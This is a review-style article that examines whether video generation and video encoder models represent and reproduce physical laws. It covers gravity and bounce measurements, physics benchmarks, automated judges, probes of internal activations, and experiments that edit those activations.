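On Earth, g is 9.81 m/s². The average g in videos from six generators ranged from 1.51 to 2.27 m/s², close to the Moon's 1.6. More detailed prompts, which gave the height and the size of the ball, did not reliably help. They raised the average for the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan from 1.81 to 2.06 but lowered the average for Google's Veo 3 from 2.27 to 1.63.

These numbers alone are weak evidence against the generators because a generated clip may not play in real time. If a clip shows a correct fall at half speed, t doubles and the implied gravity drops to a quarter, or 2.45 m/s². A delay before the fall also lowers the implied gravity. A ball dropped from 2 meters lands after 0.64 seconds, but if it first hangs in the air for half a second, the implied gravity is 3.1 m/s².

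Thozhiyoor and colleagues therefore estimated one playback speed per generator from 30 clips and used it to correct 45 others. Veo 3's average rose to 9.39, but individual clips still ranged from 1.26 to 29.11, a spread that a constant slow-motion effect cannot explain.

Their best test used two identical balls, released together from different heights in the same clip. Both should take the same time to fall any given distance, whatever the scale, gravity or playback speed. The team measured how long the lower ball took to reach the ground, then how much longer the upper ball took to fall the same distance. In Veo 3's videos, the upper ball took an average of 6.7 frames longer, which is more than a quarter of a second at 24 frames per second.

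| Generator | Average implied gravity (m/s²) | Average lag of the upper ball (frames) |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 6.7 |
| Cosmos, 2 billion parameters | 1.85 | −2.8 |
| Cosmos, 14 billion parameters | 1.51 | 4.0 |
| Wan, 5 billion parameters | 1.81 | −4.2 |
| Wan, 14 billion parameters | 2.18 | 2.2 |

The averages understate the problem because positive and negative lags partly cancel. Veo 3's lag ranged from −42 to 28 frames. These results are strong evidence that the generators did not apply the same law of falling across the whole picture. The larger versions of Wan and Cosmos did not do clearly better than the smaller ones.

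### Asking for a particular gravity or bounce

In the PhysWeep tests, the random seed determined the gravity in CogVideoX's clips, regardless of the value in the prompt. A benchmark that averaged 11.4 m/s² from one seed and 7.1 m/s² from another would report 9.3 m/s², which is close to Earth's gravity, even though neither seed's clips had that value.

Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar failure with bouncing balls when they varied the coefficient of restitution, which is the speed after a bounce divided by the speed before it. A ball with a coefficient of 0.6 should rise to 36 percent of its previous height. In CogVideoX's measurable clips, the coefficient was between 0.97 and 1.00 whatever the prompt requested, so the ball rose to at least 94 percent of its previous height. DynamiCrafter also produced almost perfect bounces. But for requests in the common range, the measurement program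 could measure only 5 percent of CogVideoX's clips and 25 percent of DynamiCrafter's.

The third generator, LTX-Video, mostly left a falling disk near its starting position, even when the prompt asked for "extremely strong gravity, like Jupiter". All three generators are older open models, and the scenes were plain drawings unlike most video. The generators did not translate the words in the prompts into physical values in these tests, but the results are weak evidence about how newer generators would perform when given realistic pictures.

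### Properties that a picture does not show

A wooden block and a painted steel block can look alike but move differently when a ball hits them. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes in which such hidden properties change while the visible setup stays nearly the same. In some, a ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of blocks, a wall of jelly or a cup of water. In others, a robot pushes a wall under different amounts of friction, or pours liquids of different viscosity from one glass into another.

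They argue that training on observations is not enough to determine the outcome in such cases. This is the non-identifiability problem of the cart with the braking driver, and it also limits what we can conclude from a single wrong video. If the starting picture fits both wood and steel, even a generator that models the dynamics of both correctly can show only one outcome, and it will sometimes be the wrong one.

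The paper's evidence about video generators is two unscored examples. LTX-2, an open generator, received the first frame of a scene and a prompt. In the cup example, the prompt stated the outcome, that the ball knocks the cup over and spills the water. The generated ball and cup still moved incorrectly after contact, and the water behaved inconsistently. This shows that LTX-2 failed to depict a described event, but it does not test whether the generator can infer a hidden property.

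The pouring scenes could provide a better test. In a simulator, Thorpe and colleagues had the robot make a fixed trial pour and compared the result with simulations at many viscosities. They estimated the viscosity from how quickly the second glass filled, how much liquid stayed behind and how much spilled. A video generator could be given the opening seconds of the same pour, once with water and once with honey, and its continuations should differ in speed. Thorpe and colleagues did not run this test on a generator.

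### Single laws and chains of laws

*Apple-π* (2026) tests newer generators on 400 mechanics cases, 243 simulated and 157 recorded from real scenes. Some cases mainly involve one law, such as a ball in free fall, while others involve several in sequence, such as an object that slides down a ramp and then flies off the end. Each model receives a first frame with labels for quantities such as mass and starting speed. The table averages results across the three groups of single-law cases.

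| Generator | Single laws | Chained laws | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.485 | 0.389 | 0.487 | 0.459 |
| VBVR-Wan 2.2 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.352 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.341 | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.270 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.288 | 0.200 | 0.310 | 0.224 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.146 |

All five generators did worse on chained laws, though two did only slightly worse. *Apple-π* attributes the drop to difficulty in carrying positions and speeds from one law to the next. But chained cases would be harder even without that difficulty. If a generator has an independent 70 percent chance of getting each of two steps right, it has only a 49 percent chance of getting both right.

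The drop on real scenes is also consistent across generators. Both groups of scenes involve the same physical laws, so *Apple-π* attributes the drop mainly to the real scenes' more complicated images. But the real recordings are separate cases, so the groups may differ in other ways too.

These scores measure more than motion because they average five tasks, which include copying the labels and writing out the correct formula in the last frame. VBVR-Wan 2.2, a version of Wan with further training on visual reasoning, scored 0.923 for copying labels and 0.001 for the formula. The task closest to ordinary video prediction, in which the generator has to show the whole motion, was hard for all five generators. Seedance 2.0 scored 0.315 on it, VBVR-Wan 2.2 scored 0.201 and the other three scored between 0.149 and 0.160.

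Two image generators, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, scored about 0.41 on the same task by drawing separate pictures for specified times. These scores are not directly comparable with those of the video generators, because the image generators did not have to produce continuous video. Still, a system can apparently place objects fairly well at a given moment without generating the frames in between.

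### Comparing a generated video with one recording

Physics-IQ compares each generated clip with one real outcome, and Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that this can penalize other plausible futures. The second take only partly corrects for this, because both takes start from the same physical conditions, and a single picture does not show how fast a ball is rolling or how heavy it is. A generator with a perfect model of physics could therefore still score below 100. Human predictions of the motion from the same picture and prompt would provide a fairer ceiling.

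Judging generators by picture similarity can also favor those with less accurate motion. Jain and Wu (2026), in *RigidBench*, gave eight generators the first frame of a simulated scene and a short description of the motion. They compared the resulting videos with the simulation on several measures, including whole-picture similarity and the error in each object's path through space. Wan 2.2 had the most similar pictures (0.925 on a scale where 1 is identical), but its path error was 2.64. Seedance 2.0 Fast had the least similar pictures (0.722) and the smallest path error (1.98). Across all eight generators, greater similarity was correlated with larger path error (0.89).

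Two versions of Seedance account for much of this pattern. Among the other six generators, the correlation is only about 0.5, which could easily be chance. Even if the reverse relationship is unreliable, picture similarity clearly did not identify the generators with the most accurate motion. Most of each picture is background, as in the videos where copying the last frame beat trained networks.

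The path errors are large. Jain and Wu divide the typical position error by the average distance between an object's start and end points. With perfect measurement, a generator that left a falling ball frozen in the air would have an error of about 1 or less. Every generator averaged nearly 2 or higher, and all had their largest errors in free fall. Some of this may be measurement error, since another network estimates depth from the generated video. Scoring a frozen clip with the same procedure would show how much of the error comes from measurement.

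### Automated judges

A test that only checks whether a clip obeys physics does not need a reference recording, so it can accept several outcomes. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) uses one program to write questions about the objects, actions and physics in a clip and another to answer them. Sora 2 scored 0.95 for objects and 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. The open generators Wan 2.1 and Cosmos scored 0.46 for physics.

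Such a gap is only as reliable as the judge's answers about physics. Khanbayov and Kurban had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that answers questions about video, rate 630 of their clips for plausibility. Its ratings barely correlated with how well the tracked motion fitted a physical law (between −0.16 and 0.08, depending on the generator). It gave 5 out of 5 to a clip in which the tracked motion broke down into noise and 1 out of 5 to a clean fall. This is strong evidence against using that judge on simple drawings, but it does not show that larger judges fail on realistic video.

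Larger models have related weaknesses. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models more than 3,300 questions about physical quantities in videos. The models relied more on memorized knowledge than on the video. A model that does this when judging generated videos could give a familiar event a good rating even if a ball falls at the wrong speed. When Thorpe and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 still pictures of their scenes, it usually named the relevant effects but often didn't predict whether the cup would tip over.

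Judges also change over time. *SPAR* (2026) scores the same benchmark twice, once with open-source judges and once with GPT-6 Sol replacing some of them. Repeating a test with a second judge shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of judge, but both judges can still make the same error.

### Other causes of a wrong video

A wrong continuation can come from missing information, a misunderstood prompt or a network that did not learn enough. To show that a generator used a shortcut, researchers need evidence of the rule it followed. One sign is that its errors consistently shift the output toward something common in the training data. In an early trial by Motamed and colleagues, Lumiere received video of a red pool table and immediately turned the table green, the usual color. Kang and colleagues' small models similarly made objects more like familiar examples.

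The pool table is a single anecdote, and it concerns appearance instead of motion. A controlled test would repaint the table and balls, keep the opening motion the same and check whether the balls take different paths. Neither Physics-IQ nor *Apple-π* isolates color this way. *RigidBench* varies objects, materials and scenes, but it changes the motion too.

Slow falls are harder to interpret because, as Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest, slow-motion footage in the training data may be one cause. If so, a slow fall could accurately continue that kind of footage, and the fault would lie in the data or in a prompt that did not specify real time. But neither slow motion nor copying ordinary footage of falling objects can explain two balls that fall at different rates in the same clip. Those clips show that the generator failed to apply the law, but not which rule it used.

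Thozhiyoor and colleagues reduced the error by training a small set of added weights for the 5-billion-parameter Wan on 100 clips of single falling balls. The average implied gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², and the upper ball's average lag shrank from −4.2 frames to −1.0, although the training clips never showed two balls. They take this as a sign that the generator had already learned some of the necessary physics. The training and test clips came from similar computer graphics, so part of the gain may reflect adaptation to those scenes. On 361 real videos of falling objects, the position error fell by only 14 percent.

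## Physical knowledge inside video models that their output does not show

A video generator could encode the right gravity in its activations and still draw a ball that falls too slowly. To test for this, researchers give a frozen generator a video with correct physics and train probes to read speed, gravity or other quantities from its activations. Freezing the weights avoids the side effects of fine-tuning, which complicated the search for Newton's law in the orbit network.

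### Speed and gravity in frozen generators

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) tested the open generators Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They simulated 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a thrown ball, varying the gravity between throws. They compressed each video, added noise and ran the generator for a single denoising step, giving it the clean first frame but no text prompt. They then used linear probes to estimate physical quantities from the activations at the ball's position. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the generator's input. The table gives the R² for equal amounts of signal and noise.

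| Generator | Speed, from input | Speed, from activations | Gravity, from input | Gravity, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The speed result is weak evidence about the generators, because the input probe did nearly as well. The gravity result is stronger evidence, because estimating gravity requires comparing the ball's position at several moments, and the input probe mostly failed to estimate it. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. Averaging the activations over the whole picture lowered the R² for gravity to between 0.13 and 0.23, so the generators store this information mainly where the ball is.

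The probes partly transferred to new scenes, such as a different floor, a soda can instead of a ball, or a new camera angle. Without adjustment they often failed, with a median R² of 0.16. Kneifl and colleagues corrected only the scale and offset of each probe's output, using ten videos from the new scene. This raised the median to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only to 0.30 for Open-Sora.

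These results show that a generator can measure motion in a video it receives, which is easier than predicting motion. Probes could still read the rolling ball's speed and direction at the highest noise level, where the noise was about 100 times as strong as the signal. The simulator chose the speed and direction at random, so the first frame does not show them, and the generator must have used faint traces of the later frames in the noise. When it generates a video, it starts from pure noise, which contains no correct fall to measure.

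The same distinction applies to a result that Kneifl and colleagues call anticipation. They could partly read a ball's post-collision speed from activations for frames before the collision. But the generator processes all frames together, so it had already received a noisy copy of the outcome.

Esmati and colleagues tested whether probes could separate possible from impossible events, using paired videos from two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel. For example, an object behind a screen might vanish in one video and stay there in the other. They ran the generator's sampling procedure backward from each finished video, instead of adding random noise, to recover the intermediate states that would have produced it. Probes on the states of a small version of Wan were right 81 percent of the time on average, while probes on the compressed video were right 50 percent of the time, which is chance.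 The compressed video must still contain the difference, since the generator computes its states from that video, but a linear probe could not detect the difference there.

The probes' accuracy depended on how closely the backward run followed the generator's path. It fell from 82 percent with 100 steps to 57 percent with 20, although the noise recovered with 20 steps still reproduced the video with only a mild loss of quality.

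### Bounciness, thickness and friction

In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for physical properties that can be inferred only from motion. They used two frozen networks, the video generator DynamiCrafter and Meta's V-JEPA 2, which predicts codes instead of pixels. For each property, they trained a small readout network on 10,000 simulated videos, then tested it on similar simulations, on simulations with different lighting, colors and camera angles, and on 100 real videos. A conventional program that measured the relevant motion directly, for instance by comparing the height of a bounce with the height of the drop, provided an upper bound. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true values.

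| Property | Method | Similar simulations | Altered simulations | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| | DynamiCrafter | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| | V-JEPA 2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Viscosity | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| | DynamiCrafter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| | V-JEPA 2 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Friction | Direct measurement | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
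| | DynamiCrafter | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| | V-JEPA 2 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Direct measurement worked well on the real videos, so they contained the information. For friction, much of the drop came from the readout. When Zhan and colleagues trained it further on real clips with other objects and surfaces, the correlation rose to 0.80 for DynamiCrafter and 0.73 for V-JEPA 2. The frozen networks had therefore encoded friction in real footage, but in a form that a readout trained only on simulations could not decode.

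DynamiCrafter failed to follow requests for bounciness in the PhysWeep tests, but those tests required it to turn words into motion, so the failure does not contradict these readouts. However, the readout was not entirely passive, because Zhan and colleagues also trained the input that replaces DynamiCrafter's text prompt, and this input can change the activations.

### The argument against predicting pixels

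V-JEPA and its successors hide part of a video and learn to predict an encoder's code for the hidden part from the visible part. VideoMAE also hides part of the video but has to reproduce the hidden pixels. If the cart moves in front of a tree, a network trained on pixels has to use some of its capacity to predict the leaves. A network that predicts codes can avoid this, because the encoder can give the same code to two frames that differ only in their leaves.

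*V-JEPA 2* (2025) used a separately trained decoder to turn the codes predicted by the model's action-conditioned version into pictures of a robot scene. The predicted cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed in place when it was open. By the final frame, the cup was slightly too low. The model responded correctly to the change of action in this scene, but one scene does not show how often it does so.

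Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, tested the argument on a larger scale. They compared two V-JEPA models with VideoMAEv2 and with VideoPrism, a Google network that learned partly by matching videos to text. All four encoders had about 300 million parameters, stayed frozen and used the same readout design to classify actions. The table shows their results on first-person kitchen videos. Their accuracy ranking was the same on Something-Something, the collection of home videos used to re-test PredNet.

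| Encoder | Correct on clean video | Correct under the strongest corruption | Accuracy kept with blocks of video removed | Changed answers that became the opposite action in reversed video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79% | 63% | 86% | 81% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 75% | 57% | 71% | 77% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54% | 37% | 54% | 61% |
| VideoPrism | 34% | 15% | 30% | 43% |

The corruptions included blur, snow and pixel noise. When a video is reversed, a network that represents the direction of time should change its prediction from "open" to "close", not to an unrelated action. A stricter test used pairs of opposite actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. A linear classifier on V-JEPA 2's codes was right only 66 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for VideoMAEv2 and 50 percent for guessing.

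Alrasheed and colleagues also used 1,992 videos of people pretending to do something, such as pick up an object. The V-JEPA models beat VideoMAEv2 on nearly every kind of action, with the largest gap where the main clue was a lack of contact. However, a smaller VideoMAE that had been fully trained on labeled videos from the same collection did about as well as the frozen V-JEPA 2. A network trained to predict pixels can therefore still learn these distinctions later from labels.

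The team tested whether the encoders' codes help with planning by pairing each frozen encoder with the same small action-conditioned predictor and planner. A simulated robot had to open a drawer or close a door. With clean images, both V-JEPA models succeeded almost every time, while VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2 failed in most attempts. With corrupted or partly hidden images, the planner succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and 1 with VideoMAEv2. On a task the predictors had not been trained on, the V-JEPA models kept about 90% of their success rate, while VideoPrism succeeded in 5 of 40 attempts and VideoMAEv2 in none.

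More training data does not seem to explain V-JEPA's lead. The first V-JEPA was trained on about 2 million clips and V-JEPA 2 on 22 million, yet they were equally accurate on Something-Something (about 70 percent) and almost equally sensitive to reversed time. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders also differ in image resolution, clip length and the kind of video they were trained on. The comparison is therefore good evidence that V-JEPA's codes are more useful for planning in these tasks, but weaker evidence that they are more useful because V-JEPA learns by predicting codes.

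Results from video generators also weaken the argument that training on appearance displaces physical knowledge. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the generator DynamiCrafter did about as well as V-JEPA 2. Esmati and colleagues report an average of 81 percent for the generator Wan and 71 percent for V-JEPA 2, but they averaged over all layers. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes on V-JEPA 2 stay near 50 percent on IntPhys for about the first third of the layers, then jump to between 85 and 95 percent. A network at 50 percent in a third of its layers and 85 percent in the rest averages 73 percent, so part of Wan's lead may come from the averaging.

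### When the code becomes too easy to predict

An encoder that can discard unpredictable details, such as the leaves, can also discard the cart. If it stores only the color of the wall behind the track, its next code is perfectly predictable, and different rooms still get different codes. Checking that the code is not constant would therefore miss this partial collapse.

A model can encode clean and damaged videos similarly and still perform poorly on the damaged ones. When Alrasheed and colleagues removed many small blocks from the Something-Something videos, the similarity between VideoPrism's codes for the clean and damaged versions stayed above 0.98, where 1 means the codes point in the same direction. But VideoPrism's accuracy fell to 2.7 percent, while V-JEPA 2.1 was still 46.1 percent accurate even though its codes changed more.

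Designers can reduce the risk of collapse by holding the target code fixed while they adjust the prediction, so that the encoder cannot lower the loss by moving the target toward the prediction. They can also require that a decoder be able to reconstruct the picture. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, studied this combination in an artificial system with 102 numbers per observation. Two were a signal that moved by exactly the amount of the action, and the other 100 were new random noise at every step.

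All 102 numbers vary by about the same amount, so leaving the signal out of the code adds only about 2 percent of the total variance to the reconstruction error. Training only on reconstruction therefore does little to penalize a network for dropping the signal when its code is small. A network trained only on a temporal objective, which rewards codes that make the next code easy to identify, kept the signal but lost most of the noise, so it could not reconstruct the observation. With both objectives and a code of 100 numbers, reconstruction was nearly as good as with the reconstruction objective alone, and the error in predicting the next code was almost 50 times lower.

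Scardecchia and Yang then applied the idea to video of real robots. They trained an image autoencoder with both kinds of objective and gave its decoder an earlier frame as well as the code, so the code did not have to store every unchanging detail. With the same training budget, a video model trained on these codes had 15 to 24 percent lower picture errors in unfamiliar scenes and long rollouts than one trained on ordinary codes. Predicting the next code was among the most effective temporal objectives, while predicting the next frame's pixels barely helped. This supports the texture argument more directly than a comparison of finished encoders, because the team could change the objective while keeping the same starting autoencoder.

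### Testing for surprise

A model that predicts codes can be tested on impossible events without a probe. The experimenter shows it the start of a video and compares the predicted code ĉ(t) with the code c(t) that the encoder computes from what actually follows:

surprise = |ĉ(t) − c(t)|

If a toy passes behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops, a model's surprise should be greater than in a matching video where the toy is still there. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA reliably separated possible from impossible videos by this measure. Even a version trained on one week of unique video did significantly better than chance. Comparable models that predicted pixels and language models that accept video both performed around chance.

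A model's surprise score is in one respect better evidence of physical knowledge than a probe's accuracy, because the score comes from the model's own prediction, while a probe learns from labeled examples of impossible events. But an event could also score high because it is unfamiliar. Toys rarely vanish in ordinary video, so a vanishing toy could produce a high score even if the model hasn't learned a general rule about objects. Testing speeds or shapes outside the training range would help separate the two explanations, as it did for the simulated balls.

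IntPhys 2 is a harder benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects hidden in more complicated ways. The IntPhys 2 paper reports that most current video models perform close to chance on it. Esmati and colleagues trained probes on the benchmark, and accuracy was between about 55 and 68 percent for all the generators and encoders they tested. Probes are trained with labels, so these accuracies cannot be compared directly with surprise scores, but they show that the high accuracy on older benchmarks did not carry over to more realistic scenes.

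### Editing the internal code

Video models could encode physical quantities without using them, as Liao and Cao's pendulum network did with energy. Editing the encoded quantity can rule this out only if the experimenter then measures the predicted motion. Several published experiments measure something else.

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a probe to recognize impossible videos from VideoMAE's activations h, and it was right 70 percent of the time. The probe's score is w·h + b, where the weights w and the constant b are learned in training. Alam then added a multiple α of the direction w/|w| to the activations, and the same probe classified every video as impossible. The formula predicts this for any w, since the edit raises the score by α|w|. Edits in later layers had no effect on the probe because it reads an earlier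 layer, which they cannot change. The experiment does not test whether VideoMAE uses the information the probe detects to predict anything.

Joseph and colleagues' edits to V-JEPA 2 have a similar limit, because they also measured the results with a probe. Changing the encoded direction of motion along one axis left an error of more than 80 degrees, while changing it along all of the dozens of axes they had found reduced the error to less than half a degree. Another of their experiments is more informative about how the network computes motion. When they suppressed attention between nearby positions and moments in the layers where direction first becomes readable, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy in distinguishing possible from impossible videos fell from 78 to 62 percent, but image classification hardly changed.

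Esmati and colleagues repeatedly regenerated a video with the video generator Wan, adding noise to a different one of its 30 blocks each time. Noise in the early blocks, especially the third to fifth, reduced the plausibility score most, although the probes had been most accurate at block 22. Block 22 may still matter, because noise added early passes through all later blocks. The plausibility score came from the probes, so it does not measure whether objects moved correctly.

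Kneifl and colleagues measured how changing a video generator's activations affected the motion it generated. They chose 52 random seeds that normally produced a ball rolling left, and pushed the activations in one layer toward the representation of rolling right during the first quarter of the denoising process. A tracking program then determined which way the ball rolled. In all three generators, the push reversed the ball's direction more often than a prompt asking for rightward motion, which alone reversed it in 30 percent of cases for Wan and less than 5 percent for the others. As a control, the team pushed the activations in the opposite direction, and no ball changed to rolling right.

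This is the strongest evidence in this group that a readable code influences a generator's output. But the edit used a separate vector for every position and moment in the video, so it may have worked partly by indicating where the ball should appear in each frame, rather than by changing a general code for direction. When the team averaged the vectors into one and applied it everywhere, weak edits had no clear effect and strong ones ruined the video. The team also found no working edit for speed or gravity.

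Rolling left and rolling right are both physically possible, so the experiment does not test a physical law. To test gravity, researchers would change the encoded value of gravity and measure how long a ball takes to land. If the generator used this value correctly, doubling it should divide the time of a fall from rest by √2, at every starting height.

### Why readable physics may not reach the output

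Vakalis points out that a network can encode a quantity, such as a ball's speed, and still update it by the wrong rule. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that their probes recover physical states but do not test whether the model has learned the laws that connect them.

A network may also fail to store a quantity because the quantity hardly affects the training loss. In one of Vakalis's artificial environments, a network could have inferred a hidden coefficient from the sequence of observations, but using it would have improved the next-token loss by only about 0.3 percent. Probes could not find the coefficient in a network trained only to predict the next token. They could find it when Vakalis added an output that had to predict the coefficient and kept the type of network, the data and the number of training steps the same.

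A model may store a quantity but derive it from an unexpected source. Vakalis built a variable that a network could learn either from single frames or from changes over time. The network used single frames, even when losing the information from changes over time would have raised the training loss more. When Vakalis removed the single-frame source, the network learned the variable from the changes, with an R² of 0.90. Finding speed in a video model with a probe therefore does not show that the model calculated it from motion. In the simulations with slow red balls and fast blue ones, a model could have inferred speed from color alone.

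Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, propose one way a generator's design can spoil its motion. They followed a small version of Wan as it turned noise into a video of a bouncing basketball. At first, each frame had several candidate positions for the ball. Within about five of the 50 denoising steps, the generator settled on one position per frame. A small group of attention heads, which pass information between parts of the video or from the prompt, controlled this process. Switching these heads off made the ball's path collapse, while switching off many others changed the ball's size but barely changed its path.

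The generator's attention also weakens with distance within the picture. If the ball's position becomes fixed early in one frame, nearby candidate positions in the next frame get more attention than distant ones, even when the ball is fast and should have moved far. Li and colleagues argue that this can leave the ball floating or frozen. When they reduced the weakening during parts of denoising, the videos scored better on physical common sense, with and without retraining. This supports their explanation, although most of the detailed analysis concerns one prompt. It also suggests that some physical errors arise while positions are being set, so these errors don't necessarily mean that the generator lacks information about motion.
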